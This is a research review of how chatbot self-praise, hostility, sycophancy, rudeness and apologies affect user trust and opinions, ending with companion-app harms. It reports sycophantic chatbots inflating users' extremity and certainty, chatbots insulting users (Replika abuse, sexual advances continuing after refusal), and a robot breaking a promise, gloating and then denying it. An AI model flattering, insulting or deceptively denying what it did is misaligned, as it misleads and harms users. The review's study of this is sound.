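Grundke's dissertation reports that, contrary to expectations, people who felt more threatened by a machine were more willing to interact with it, perhaps because a machine that outperforms people is also useful. Participants felt their status was threatened when the machine could do work tasks better than humans. In a laboratory experiment, 104 people interacted with a robot called NAO, and in an online version, 589 people interacted with a simulated AI.

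A chatbot that only claims to be superior gives people no evidence of its ability, unlike a machine that performs better. The robot videos also used a narrator, and people believe praise from others more than self-praise. A chatbot's own claim might therefore be less convincing and less threatening. It could also be more irritating than a narrator's description, because boasting is rude.

People especially doubt claims of moral superiority. In the *Moral Turing Test* study, they thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, rating this 2.62 on average on the same scale as before. But people who reject a chatbot's claim to be morally superior may still take its moral advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people received identical moral advice, attributed to either ChatGPT or a human moral advisor.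 Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT considered the source less authoritative but the advice more plausible. When the advice included an argument, they rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.79 for the human advisor.

Evidence on hostility is also indirect. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, researchers told participants that a conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or none, though everyone used the same AI. People who believed it cared found it more trustworthy and empathetic and thought it performed better. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, one of the researchers described a feedback loop in which users and the AI respond to each other. If a chatbot said that humans should be enslaved, users might become suspicious, and their suspicion might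 change its later replies.

However, the information about motives came from the researchers, not the AI. People who came to believe that the AI cared may also have been more favorable toward AI to begin with. Few statements about manipulative motives are as extreme as a call to enslave humanity, which some users would take as a joke or malfunction.

Claims of superiority will probably annoy or worry some readers, and an openly hostile claim will probably reduce trust in the chatbot's intentions. The evidence gives little reason to think that either kind of claim would make people rely on the chatbot more. They may not rely on it less, though, since they may still use output that works.

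Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same answers and changing only the sentence before them. One group would see no claim, while each of the others would see a claim of skill, of superiority to humans or of hostility toward humans. Measuring the weight of advice and how often people checked the answers would show whether they acted on the claim as well as whether they disliked it. The group that saw no claim would provide the comparison missing from the first self-praise study.

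## Flattering, neutral and disagreeable chatbots: what changes opinions

A chatbot can disagree politely or agree rudely ("Even an idiot like you got this one right"), so researchers would have to vary disagreement and rudeness separately to learn whether an unpleasant chatbot persuades less. Most have varied only the disagreement and kept the chatbot civil. As a result, there is a fair amount of evidence on whether contradiction changes people's minds, but very little on whether insults make a chatbot less persuasive.

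In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots with a party allegiance always respectfully agreed or disagreed with participants. Most people could tell which kind they had talked to, but the disagreement was not clear to everyone, possibly because the chatbots were so respectful.

### Three experiments on political opinions

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what is warranted. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, compared sycophantic chatbots with disagreeable ones in three experiments involving 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their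 view. They then had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o and gave the ratings again:

- **Flattering:** the researchers told it to validate the person's view.
- **Disagreeable:** they told it to question that view and open the person up to others.
- **Unprompted:** they gave it no instructions.
- **Control:** it talked about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, also used Claude and Gemini.

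*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, people who talked to the flattering chatbot became more extreme by 2.68 percentage points, and people who talked to the disagreeable one became less extreme by 2.28 points. Flattery also raised certainty by 4.04 points. The unprompted chatbot did not significantly change extremity, though the researchers had expected it to act like the flattering one.

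The comparison with the control group shows that contradiction itself lowered extremity. According to the paper's abstract, disagreeable chatbots also lowered certainty. Iyer gives a figure only for extremity, so the size of the effect on certainty is unclear. The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) summarize the findings more cautiously in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, writing that the prompted chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

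These changes are small enough that a firm supporter of gun control who moved two points would still be a firm supporter. A less extreme opinion is also not necessarily more accurate, since a strong opinion may be right.

The effects on how people saw the chatbots were more obvious. People enjoyed the flattering chatbots more and chose them over the disagreeable ones. They thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

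In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had some of the flattering and disagreeable chatbots give facts about the issue, while others only agreed or disagreed. People who had talked to the flattering chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. One-sided facts therefore seem to have caused most of the change in opinion, while validation made the conversation enjoyable.

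This suggests that people can dislike a chatbot and still learn something from it that changes their minds, though this may not hold for everyone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots designed to persuade them from a political standpoint. The chatbots influenced attitudes, but the conversations suggested that people with moderate views were easier to convince, while some with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers call this finding exploratory.

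### Whether tone changes the effect of agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied agreement and tone separately. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person in that position in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. Half the replies were warm, informal and humanlike, and half were neutral and machinelike.

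On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read an endorsement felt about two points more "in the right" than people who read disapproval. They were also about 1.4 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Tone did not significantly affect either result, and it did not significantly change the effect of endorsement.

The pattern was similar when 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat, but the effects were smaller, about 1.0 and 0.5 points. Cheng and colleagues also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Participants apologized or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after disapproval and 50% of those written after endorsement.

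People tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval, so the researchers had no neutral reply for comparison and couldn't separate the effect of endorsement from that of disapproval. A machinelike tone is also very different from an insulting one.

Tone did slightly affect moral trust, which is trust in the chatbot's integrity. Agreement raised moral trust less when the reply was warm than when it was machinelike, though this result was only just statistically significant.

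In another experiment, with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues gave everyone the machinelike replies but labeled them as coming from either an AI or a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, by about one point out of seven for moral trust, but its replies affected their judgments just as much.

Research on conspiracy theories also suggests that a friendly tone isn't essential. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory the participant believed. Among 1,297 people, the reduction in belief held up across most versions. David Rand, who studies such conversations, told Nieman Lab that the chatbot was normally very polite and tried hard to build rapport, but did just as well when researchers told it to present only the facts. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* likewise reports no measurable difference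 between a neutral and a humanlike tone.

### Compliments and a shifting position

A chatbot's tone may affect people's trust in it more than it affects their opinions. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. For half the participants, it then shifted toward that opinion, and for the rest it continued to give both sides. In each group, it complimented some people warmly and kept a neutral, professional tone with others.

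Afterwards, people rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, based on whether it felt artificial, insincere or as if it were pretending in order to please them. The last column of the table shows how many of the people who began with a positive or negative view of self-driving cars kept or strengthened that view.

| Chatbot | Authenticity (1–7) | Kept or strengthened their view |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments, shifts toward the user | 3.55 | 67.9% |
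| Compliments, stays balanced | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Neutral tone, shifts toward the user | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral tone, stays balanced | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Participants found a complimentary chatbot less authentic when it shifted toward their opinion, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. When the chatbot's tone was neutral, the same shift made it seem more authentic. One man thought it had come around to his view because he was making good points.

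Sun and Wang conclude that shifting lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised it in the neutral one. They inferred this indirectly, by combining an estimate of how the chatbot's behavior affected authenticity with an estimate of how trust varied with authenticity. This is weaker evidence than a direct difference in trust between the groups, partly because people who liked the chatbot may have rated it higher on everything.

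Compliments also made the chatbot seem more like a social partner, which was linked to more trust, so their effects may have been mixed. The shifting chatbot also provoked less reactance, whatever its tone.

The two chatbots may also have differed little in tone. Asked how warm, friendly and complimentary the chatbot was on a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the complimentary one 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. That difference is statistically significant but tiny, given that the researchers had told one chatbot to praise people and the other not to.

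Opinions about self-driving cars did not change significantly overall, and most people moved by no more than one point on the seven-point scale. The percentages in the table, including the 72.9%, cover both people who became more convinced and people whose views stayed the same. Among people whose views were reinforced, the average change was slightly larger with the balanced chatbots.

Sun and Wang left out a hostile chatbot, reasoning that hostility is a different phenomenon from sycophancy and that developers train commercial systems to avoid it. That training does not always work, as Yuanbao's users discovered.

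### What rudeness might add

Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* points out that experiments on AI persuasion have mostly left out incivility, although people often form political opinions amid hostility. The article cites some evidence that persuasion is harder in a conflict. Ludlage's rude version of GPT-5-mini insulted its users' views, but Ludlage measured only their emotions. An experiment that presented the same arguments in polite or insulting language, then measured users' opinions, would fill much of the gap.

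According to Nieman Lab, Rand guesses that debunking would work less well if the chatbot were outright rude. This is plausible even though removing the politeness made no difference. An insult, unlike a plain list of facts, gives readers something to resent and a reason to stop reading or to argue about the insult instead. One person who received the disapproving slips tested by Cox and colleagues found them unconvincing and compared them to a comedy routine.

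Research on discussions between people suggests that rudeness may drive some participants away. In a survey reported in *Thread With Caution* (2022), 29 of 47 people who could sometimes tell when an online discussion was about to turn uncivil said that sensing this made them less willing to take part. Two said it made them more willing, and 16 said it had no effect. Someone who leaves a conversation early misses the remaining arguments, so rudeness could reduce persuasion even if the arguments were just as convincing.

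People may also tolerate less rudeness from a machine than from each other. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) examined how bystanders in online communities reacted to a chatbot that answered hateful posts. Bystanders expected the chatbot to remain objective and avoid a harsh tone, but often wrote harsh replies themselves. One participant found this a good way to vent but wanted the AI only in a supporting role.

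Disagreement can seem unfriendly, so users who call a chatbot rude may mean only that it disagreed with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people prepared for a group discussion with a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or stayed balanced. Trust differed significantly between the three chatbots. People typically described the supportive and balanced ones as friendly and knowledgeable, but some complained that the opposing one was rigid and inconsistent.

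### Better judgment from a less popular chatbot

Political opinions rarely have an agreed right answer, so experiments on them can't easily show whether contradiction improves judgment. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle with a right answer. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed another sequence that followed the rule.

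Many people might guess that the numbers go up by two. An agreeable chatbot would then show 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why this is misleading:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the sequence under the guess / probability under the real rule)

Suppose that 10 sequences fit someone's guess and 100 fit the real rule, and that the person considers the two equally likely. If they think the chatbot picks sequences at random from those that fit the real rule, 8-10-12 has a probability of 1/10 under their guess and 1/100 under the real rule. The odds on their guess rise from even to 10 to 1, and a second such sequence raises them to 100 to 1, which makes them 99% sure of a wrong answer. But the chatbot chose those sequences because they fitted the guess, so they were not evidence for it. A sequence such as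 2-8-14 would have ruled out the guess.

People found the rule more often with a chatbot instructed to contradict their guesses (14.1%) than with the ordinary chatbot (5.9%). They did best (29.5%) with a chatbot that took sequences from a random list, regardless of their guesses. Contradiction may have helped less because a sequence chosen to contradict one guess can suggest another wrong one. For example, 2-8-14 goes up in equal steps, so someone might conclude that equal steps are the rule.

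In their analysis of confidence, Batista and Griffiths had to leave out people who stopped before giving a final rating. This excluded 16.1% of the people who got random sequences but only 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. People may have been more inclined to give up when the chatbot did not support them.

People also seem to notice some benefit from being challenged in everyday matters. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People liked a validating chatbot better and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to a challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. A chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effects as the validating one. The longer replies suggest that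 people challenged by the chatbot were at least thinking harder, though feeling that they had learned more doesn't prove that their judgment improved.

In the last of five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. The challenging version pointed out flaws in their reasoning but had the same instructions on tone as the others. When asked which version they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance.

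People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice, whereas Rathje's participants had called disagreeable chatbots biased. The topic may explain the difference, since people expect political arguments to be partisan. But Ibrahim and colleagues' finding also comes from people who had just picked the challenging version and were bound to think better of it than most.

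In the study before that, researchers divided 1,364 people among the three versions and a group that used no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the person was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic version felt better after the conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice than people with the neutral or challenging version. They were also more certain of their views than people with the challenging version, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one.

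Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three versions, so being challenged did not noticeably drive people away. But participants received a $10 bonus for completing every session, while an ordinary user who tires of being contradicted can switch to another chatbot.

Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make chatbots agreeable, but agreeable chatbots don't always seem to reinforce people's views. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than they did without a chat. The chatbot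 also made people more accurate in tasks with a right answer.

A more sycophantic version weakened this effect, and people found it less useful and enjoyable. The researchers also found no evidence that flattery made criticism easier to accept. A developer could probably remove some flattery without making the chatbot less persuasive or popular, but these findings do not show that users would tolerate insults.

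## Losing trust and winning it back

Language models apologize readily, and a chatbot can do so immediately after insulting someone. Whether the apology restores any trust depends partly on what the user thinks went wrong.

### Malfunction or contempt

A competence violation breaks trust through poor performance, such as a wrong answer, while an integrity violation breaks it by suggesting bad values or intent, such as contempt or deceit. An insult can look like either. The man whose request Yuanbao dismissed as "dumb" might have decided that the software was faulty, or that the system or the company behind it had no respect for him.

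*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains that people draw different conclusions from single acts when judging competence and honesty. They treat one failure as weak evidence of incompetence, because skilled people sometimes perform badly, but one outstanding success as strong evidence of skill. They judge honesty the other way round. They assume that an honest person never embezzles, so they see someone who steals once as a thief. Good behavior afterwards does little to change that judgment, because thieves also behave well when it suits them.

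An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a reliable chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and an unreliable one 20%. A wrong answer multiplies the odds that the chatbot is unreliable by 0.20/0.05, or 4. Each correct answer multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, so about eight correct answers cancel its effect. Now suppose a well-trained chatbot insults its user once in 10,000 messages and a badly trained one once in 100. One insult multiplies the odds of bad training by 100, and each civil message multiplies them by only 0.99/0.9999. The user would need about 460 civil messages to restore the original odds.

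People may be more likely to see a failure as a malfunction when a machine is responsible. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but a human more harshly for a failure of integrity or goodwill. That fits the finding in Ludlage's thesis that rudeness made people less angry when they knew it came from a chatbot. The wording of the insult probably matters too. An obscenity in the middle of a New Year greeting looks like a fault, whereas a fluent put-down about the user's request looks more like an opinion.

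### Four ways to repair trust

Most research on trust repair covers four responses, which a chatbot could use after calling someone stupid:

- **Apology:** "I'm sorry I called you stupid. That was my fault."
- **Denial:** "I didn't insult you. Someone must have tampered with my instructions."
- **Explanation:** "A faulty update made my replies hostile today."
- **Promise:** "I won't insult you again."

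An apology expresses remorse and admits guilt, while a denial rejects the blame and offers an outside cause, according to Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction). People often combine such responses, for example by apologizing and promising to do better.

Kim and colleagues predicted that apology would work better after a competence violation and denial after an integrity violation. They reasoned that someone who apologizes admits guilt but signals that they mean to change, while someone who denies the violation may leave some doubt about guilt but implies that there is nothing to change. Admitting guilt should do little harm after a competence violation, because one failure is weak evidence of incompetence and people are willing to believe in improvement. After an integrity violation, admitting guilt is damning and people discount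 the promise of reform.

### The accused accountant

In a test of this, 200 business students imagined they were hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that people at her old firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. The accusation was either that she had not known the tax rules or that she had understated the income on purpose. She then either apologized, accepting responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

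The results mostly supported the prediction. When the applicant was accused of dishonesty, students thought she had more integrity if she denied it than if she apologized, and they were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility. When she was accused of ignorance, an apology generally worked better than a denial. The pattern did not appear in students' ratings of her competence or their general willingness to take a risk on her.

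Neither response seems to have restored trust completely. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the unproven accusation alone sharply lowered trust. Students in the main experiment trusted the applicant more than the pilot group had just after the accusation, but generally less than the pilot group had before it.

A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accounting board that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The original pattern remained, but overall, students also trusted a guilty applicant more if she had apologized, and an innocent one more if she had denied the accusation. The exception was an applicant guilty of deliberate wrongdoing, who scored almost as well on most measures if she had lied about it as if she had apologized.

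An insulted chatbot user's situation resembles that last case, because the insult is still on the screen and no ruling is needed to prove it. If the user reads it as contempt, the accountant experiments suggest that neither an apology nor a denial will help much. The comparison is loose, since the insulted user is the victim, while the students were judging a stranger accused of wronging somebody else and had no history with the applicant. Kim and colleagues mention earlier research in which admitting fault restored cooperation better than denial after short interactions, but denial could work better after longer ones. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year might therefore respond differently from a new user.

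### A robot that gloated

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, tested the same two responses with a robot that had broken a promise. At Yale University, 82 people each played ten rounds of a shooting game against NAO, a small humanoid robot. Before the third round, the robot said it was really good at the game and promised not to immobilize the player's spaceship. It then immobilized the ship anyway. With some players it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, so the act looked like a mistake. With the others it gloated, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologized or denied having pushed the button.

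In the next round, players could take revenge by immobilizing the robot, which earned them an average of 58 points, or blast asteroids, which earned them an average of 90. They were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot had gloated and then denied what it did. Whether the robot had gloated or claimed a mistake also influenced players' choices over the rest of the game.

Denial after an apparent integrity violation was therefore the worst combination for the robot, although Kim and colleagues had found denial the better response for the accountant. The most likely reason is that the accountant might have been telling the truth, whereas the players had just seen the robot commit the violation. A chatbot that denies an insult is in the same position as the robot if the user can scroll up and read the insult.

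The gloating robot is one of the closest cases to a hostile chatbot, but gloating over a game is milder than attacking someone's intelligence, and the robot had also broken a promise. Every player heard the robot boast that it was good at the game, so the experiment cannot show whether boasting made the betrayal worse.

Other robot experiments also offer little support for denial as a way to regain trust. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation after both competence and integrity violations. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let down its human partner, either morally or through poor performance, and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation or silence. Moral failures damaged moral trust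 and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than performance failures did. Compensation was the most effective response and also reduced discomfort.

A chatbot company could compensate an insulted user with a free month, but that makes up for lost money or time more easily than for lost respect, and the user might reasonably not want another month. Earlier research is less favorable to compensation than the robot experiment. In that research, apologies that acknowledged and explained the failure built more trust than compensation alone.

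### Whether the explanation is an error or a choice

An explanation can help or hurt depending on the reason it gives. Kox and colleagues had people carry out a simulated military mission with a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk.

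The participants repeatedly rated the partner's ability, integrity and benevolence (concern for the participants' interests). Admitting an error repaired all three, while admitting a deliberate choice repaired only belief in the partner's ability. The results did not differ between human and robot partners. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a similar result from a robot navigation task, in which blaming outside factors was the most effective explanation and admitting an integrity problem was the least. It also cites an evacuation experiment in which fewer people followed a robot that tried to repair trust after a failure than one that did so during the failure.

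By the same logic, "a fault made my replies hostile" should restore more trust than "I was designed to be brutally honest". The second explanation might convince users that the chatbot is working properly, but they would then have reason to expect more hostility. However, Kox and colleagues studied a risky route rather than insults, and users may be less willing to believe that a well-aimed insult was an accident.

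### Apologies from language models

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, tested apologies written for language-model chatbots. They showed 162 people three conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot making a mistake. It suggested nursing or teaching to her when she had said she liked problem-solving, it invented a reference, and it gave a reservation time that seemed wrong. For each mistake, participants compared three apologies, two at a time:

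- A rote apology was little more than "I'm sorry".
- An explanatory apology said what had caused the mistake, such as stereotypes in the training data.
- An empathic apology concentrated on the harm to Alice and on regret.

The correction that followed was the same each time, so only the apology varied.

People generally preferred explanations, but after the career advice they preferred empathy, because it acknowledged how the remark might have felt. They had no clear preference after the invented reference. Of the three mistakes, the career advice is the closest to an insult or condescension, because the chatbot made an assumption about Alice herself. Perhaps people want to know what caused a factual error, but when the error is about them, they want the chatbot to acknowledge its effect.

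One risk of that recommendation is that a sympathetic apology might soothe someone's feelings but lower their opinion of the software. The customer service research by Han, Yin and Zhang found signs that a chatbot seemed less competent when it expressed sympathy for trouble it had caused. The situations differ, though, because those customers had a practical problem to solve and nobody had made an assumption about their sex.

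Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people preferred but did not measure trust. Participants had to choose one of two apologies on Alice's behalf and could not continue without one, and the conversation always ended with Alice satisfied. Someone whom a chatbot has just called worthless may be harder to satisfy. The researchers also note that a rote apology for serious harm can itself be insulting, so developers have reason not to rely on a stock "I'm sorry".

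The best way to repair trust may also depend on the user. In the doctoral thesis *Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search*, Omodara (2025) tested apology, compensation and explanation after a financial chatbot made errors. A statistical model used people's personalities to predict which strategy would work best for them, and was right 73.4% of the time. Omodara also found that empathy and personalized content reduced the loss of trust after minor failures, which suggests that a chatbot's earlier conduct affects how much trust it later has to repair.

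### How far a single failure spreads

Some failures may need little repair because users do not hold them against the chatbot for long. In *Effects of Prior Experience, Gender, and Age on Trust*, Law, van As and Følstad had 251 people use a fictional bank's chatbot for three tasks, such as finding the interest rate on a loan. The chatbot used AI to work out what people were asking for, then gave a matching answer. For some participants, it failed to understand one request, and either recovered when they rephrased it or never did.

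People whose problem went unsolved had the least trust in the chatbot's help with that task, but this loss of trust did not carry over to the next task. People's earlier habits were linked to larger differences in trust. Those most inclined to use customer service chatbots rated their overall trust in this one at 5.13 out of 7, compared with 3.71 for those least inclined.

An insult may reduce trust in a chatbot across more tasks than a misunderstanding does. A chatbot that can't understand a question about loans might still be able to book an appointment, so the user has reason to judge each task separately, but contempt for the user isn't limited to one task. Timing may also matter. Sebo and colleagues cite research in which failures at the start of an interaction hurt a robot's trustworthiness more than later ones. If the same is true of insults, a chatbot that is rude in its second message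 will have more trouble regaining trust than one that is rude after months of good service.

### Repeated violations and broken promises

Even a good apology may not fully restore trust after a third mistake. Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made mistakes and followed each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of the four had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). These were performance failures, which a single apology should repair most easily.

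Promising to do better carries an extra risk, because the next failure breaks the promise. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues tested apologies with added warnings or promises, using a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its movements. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews research on trust repair, reports that trust drops more sharply after a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs.

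A chatbot that claims never to be wrong is in effect making a promise that its next mistake will break. The Chinese chatbot that offered ¥100,000 if it was mistaken made that promise explicit. After such a chatbot makes a mistake, a modest correction would probably repair trust better than another assurance of accuracy.

Attempts to repair trust have a small average effect, even without repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, found conflicting results in research on robot apologies: three studies found that apologies repaired trust, three found that they did not, and one found that they made it worse. Three years later, they pooled the results of 22 robot studies, with 3,763 participants in total, in a meta-analysis that compared each repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood told Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots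 struggle to repair broken human trust*, that the overall effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

This average probably overstates how well trust repair works after an insult. Kox and colleagues note that most research on repairing trust in robots concerns errors and technical failures, which should be easier to forgive than apparent contempt. However, unlike the robots in these studies, a language model can write an apology that refers to exactly what it said and why that was wrong. Whether that makes a practical difference is an open question. A simple experiment could test it by having a language model insult people, then comparing how a specific apology, a stock apology and no apology affect trust and later use.

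### Blaming the model or its maker

Users can also distrust the company. Kox and colleagues argue that machines have no intentions of their own, so a machine's choices ultimately reflect those of its developers. They give the example of a security robot that patrols a parking lot and invades people's privacy. People may come to mistrust both the robot and the organizations that built and deployed it, because it is doing what someone designed it to do.

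This is an argument rather than a measured result, but earlier evidence is consistent with it. One of Pepper's opponents couldn't blame the robot for its put-downs because someone had programmed it that way. People who read companion-app messages in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm were more likely to say that the company deserved to be sued. Neither result shows how users divide blame between the chatbot and the company after an insult. They may well get angry at the chatbot in the moment and at the company later, after thinking about it.

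Which repair makes sense depends partly on whether users blame the model or the company. The company can replace a model that users distrust and start again, but users who distrust the company itself will also distrust the replacement.

The company is also better placed than the chatbot to apologize, because it can accept legal and moral responsibility and change the product. Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of a full apology, including accepting responsibility, having the standing to accept it, being sincere and committing to reform. A chatbot can produce sentences that express all of these, but it arguably has no beliefs or intentions to make them sincere.

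In response to the public episodes, Microsoft capped the length of Bing's sessions and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone. Tencent and xAI offered explanations, and Tencent also apologized.

Tencent called its chatbot's outburst a "low-probability anomaly", which presented it as an error, and Kox's experiment suggests that people forgive errors more easily than choices. But the company gave no cause, and another outburst a month later made the claim of low probability harder to believe. xAI's explanation was more informative but also more awkward, because people at the company had written or approved the instruction to be unafraid of offending anyone. Even if the posts were unintended, the company chose the instruction, so this kind of explanation can shift blame from the model to its maker.

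Public episodes can't show which of these repairs worked, because users saw the news coverage, the apology and the changed product at about the same time, and the companies differed in many other ways. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery*, a study of ordinary businesses, compares six ways for a company to recover its customers' trust after integrity or competence violations, and reports that apology and denial were the most effective. They affected customers' satisfaction and loyalty by changing how trustworthy the company seemed. But a company that denied a widely shared screenshot would take a considerable risk, since the chat logs could prove it wrong.

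### When trust should stay lost

In all of these experiments, higher trust counts as success, but restoring trust is desirable only if the system deserves it. If the fault is still there, a persuasive apology leaves the user more exposed to the next failure than distrust would. Esterwood advises that a robot should master its task before it tries to regain trust.

A chatbot's promise to improve is especially doubtful. A language model doesn't normally retrain itself during a conversation, so a promise like "I won't insult you again" may affect its next few replies but not later conversations. A memory feature could store a note about what happened, but the tendency that produced the insult would remain until the developer corrected it.

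Language models' apologies also may not reliably predict what they do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes experiments in which two AI agents chose whether to cooperate, and could apologize and offer compensation after a bad outcome. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation often went together with cooperation by both agents after one had exploited the other. Across all the models, though, neither friendly language nor compensation consistently predicted better behavior. A Mistral model gave the same apology about rebuilding trust in two trials, but paid three units of compensation in one and nothing in the other. The paper recommends judging repair by how the agents act afterward.

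Individual users can rarely tell whether a developer has stopped a chatbot from insulting people, because insults are too uncommon. If a chatbot insults its user once in 10,000 messages, someone who sends 50 messages a day will wait 200 days, on average, for the next insult, so several months without one wouldn't prove that the problem had been fixed.

A developer can check much faster by running the repaired model through simulated conversations like the ones that went wrong. If n independent messages contain no insults, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 messages without an insult. Publishing that result, along with the rate before the repair, would give users a better reason to return than an apology from the chatbot.

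## Users at greater risk: people in distress and people prone to delusion

Most of the experiments described so far report average effects on volunteers, few of whom were likely in serious distress. A hostile message may do more harm to someone already in distress, and a grandiose one may convince someone inclined to believe it.

Researchers have collected many hostile chatbot messages but have rarely measured how they affect distressed users. They also have entire conversations with users who have delusions, but they can't easily tell whether the chatbot caused the belief.

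### Hostile messages from companion apps

Many people turn to companion apps because they are lonely or under stress, so hostility there is likely to reach people who find it hard to shrug off. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the companion app Replika through public posts on its largest Reddit forum from March 2017 to March 2023. Users often posted screenshots of their conversations, and the researchers extracted 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. They coded 2,000 by hand, had GPT-4o code the rest, and found harmful behavior by the chatbot in 29.3% of the excerpts.

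Harassment and violence accounted for 34.3% of the harmful cases. The largest part was sexual misconduct, including advances that continued after the user said no. Verbal abuse and hate accounted for 9.4%. About two-thirds of that was abusive language, such as "You're worthless" and "You can't even get a girlfriend", and the rest was prejudice against groups. Abusive language appeared in 658 excerpts, a little under 2% of those collected.

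Replika's replies dismissed users' feelings or needs about twice as often as they were abusive. When one user wanted to talk about their feelings, Replika, which was sold as a sympathetic listener, replied, "Your feelings? Nah, I'd rather not." This reply resembles the exclusion that hurt people in the ball-tossing game Cyberball, although it doesn't attack the user's character.

These percentages do not show how often Replika behaved badly in ordinary use, because people chose which screenshots to post. Some had provoked it, as in one popular challenge where users gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. The posts end in early 2023, so they are weak evidence about the language models that companion apps use now. Some users swore back at Replika or wrote that it had upset them, but many posts included no reaction, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effects on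 users.

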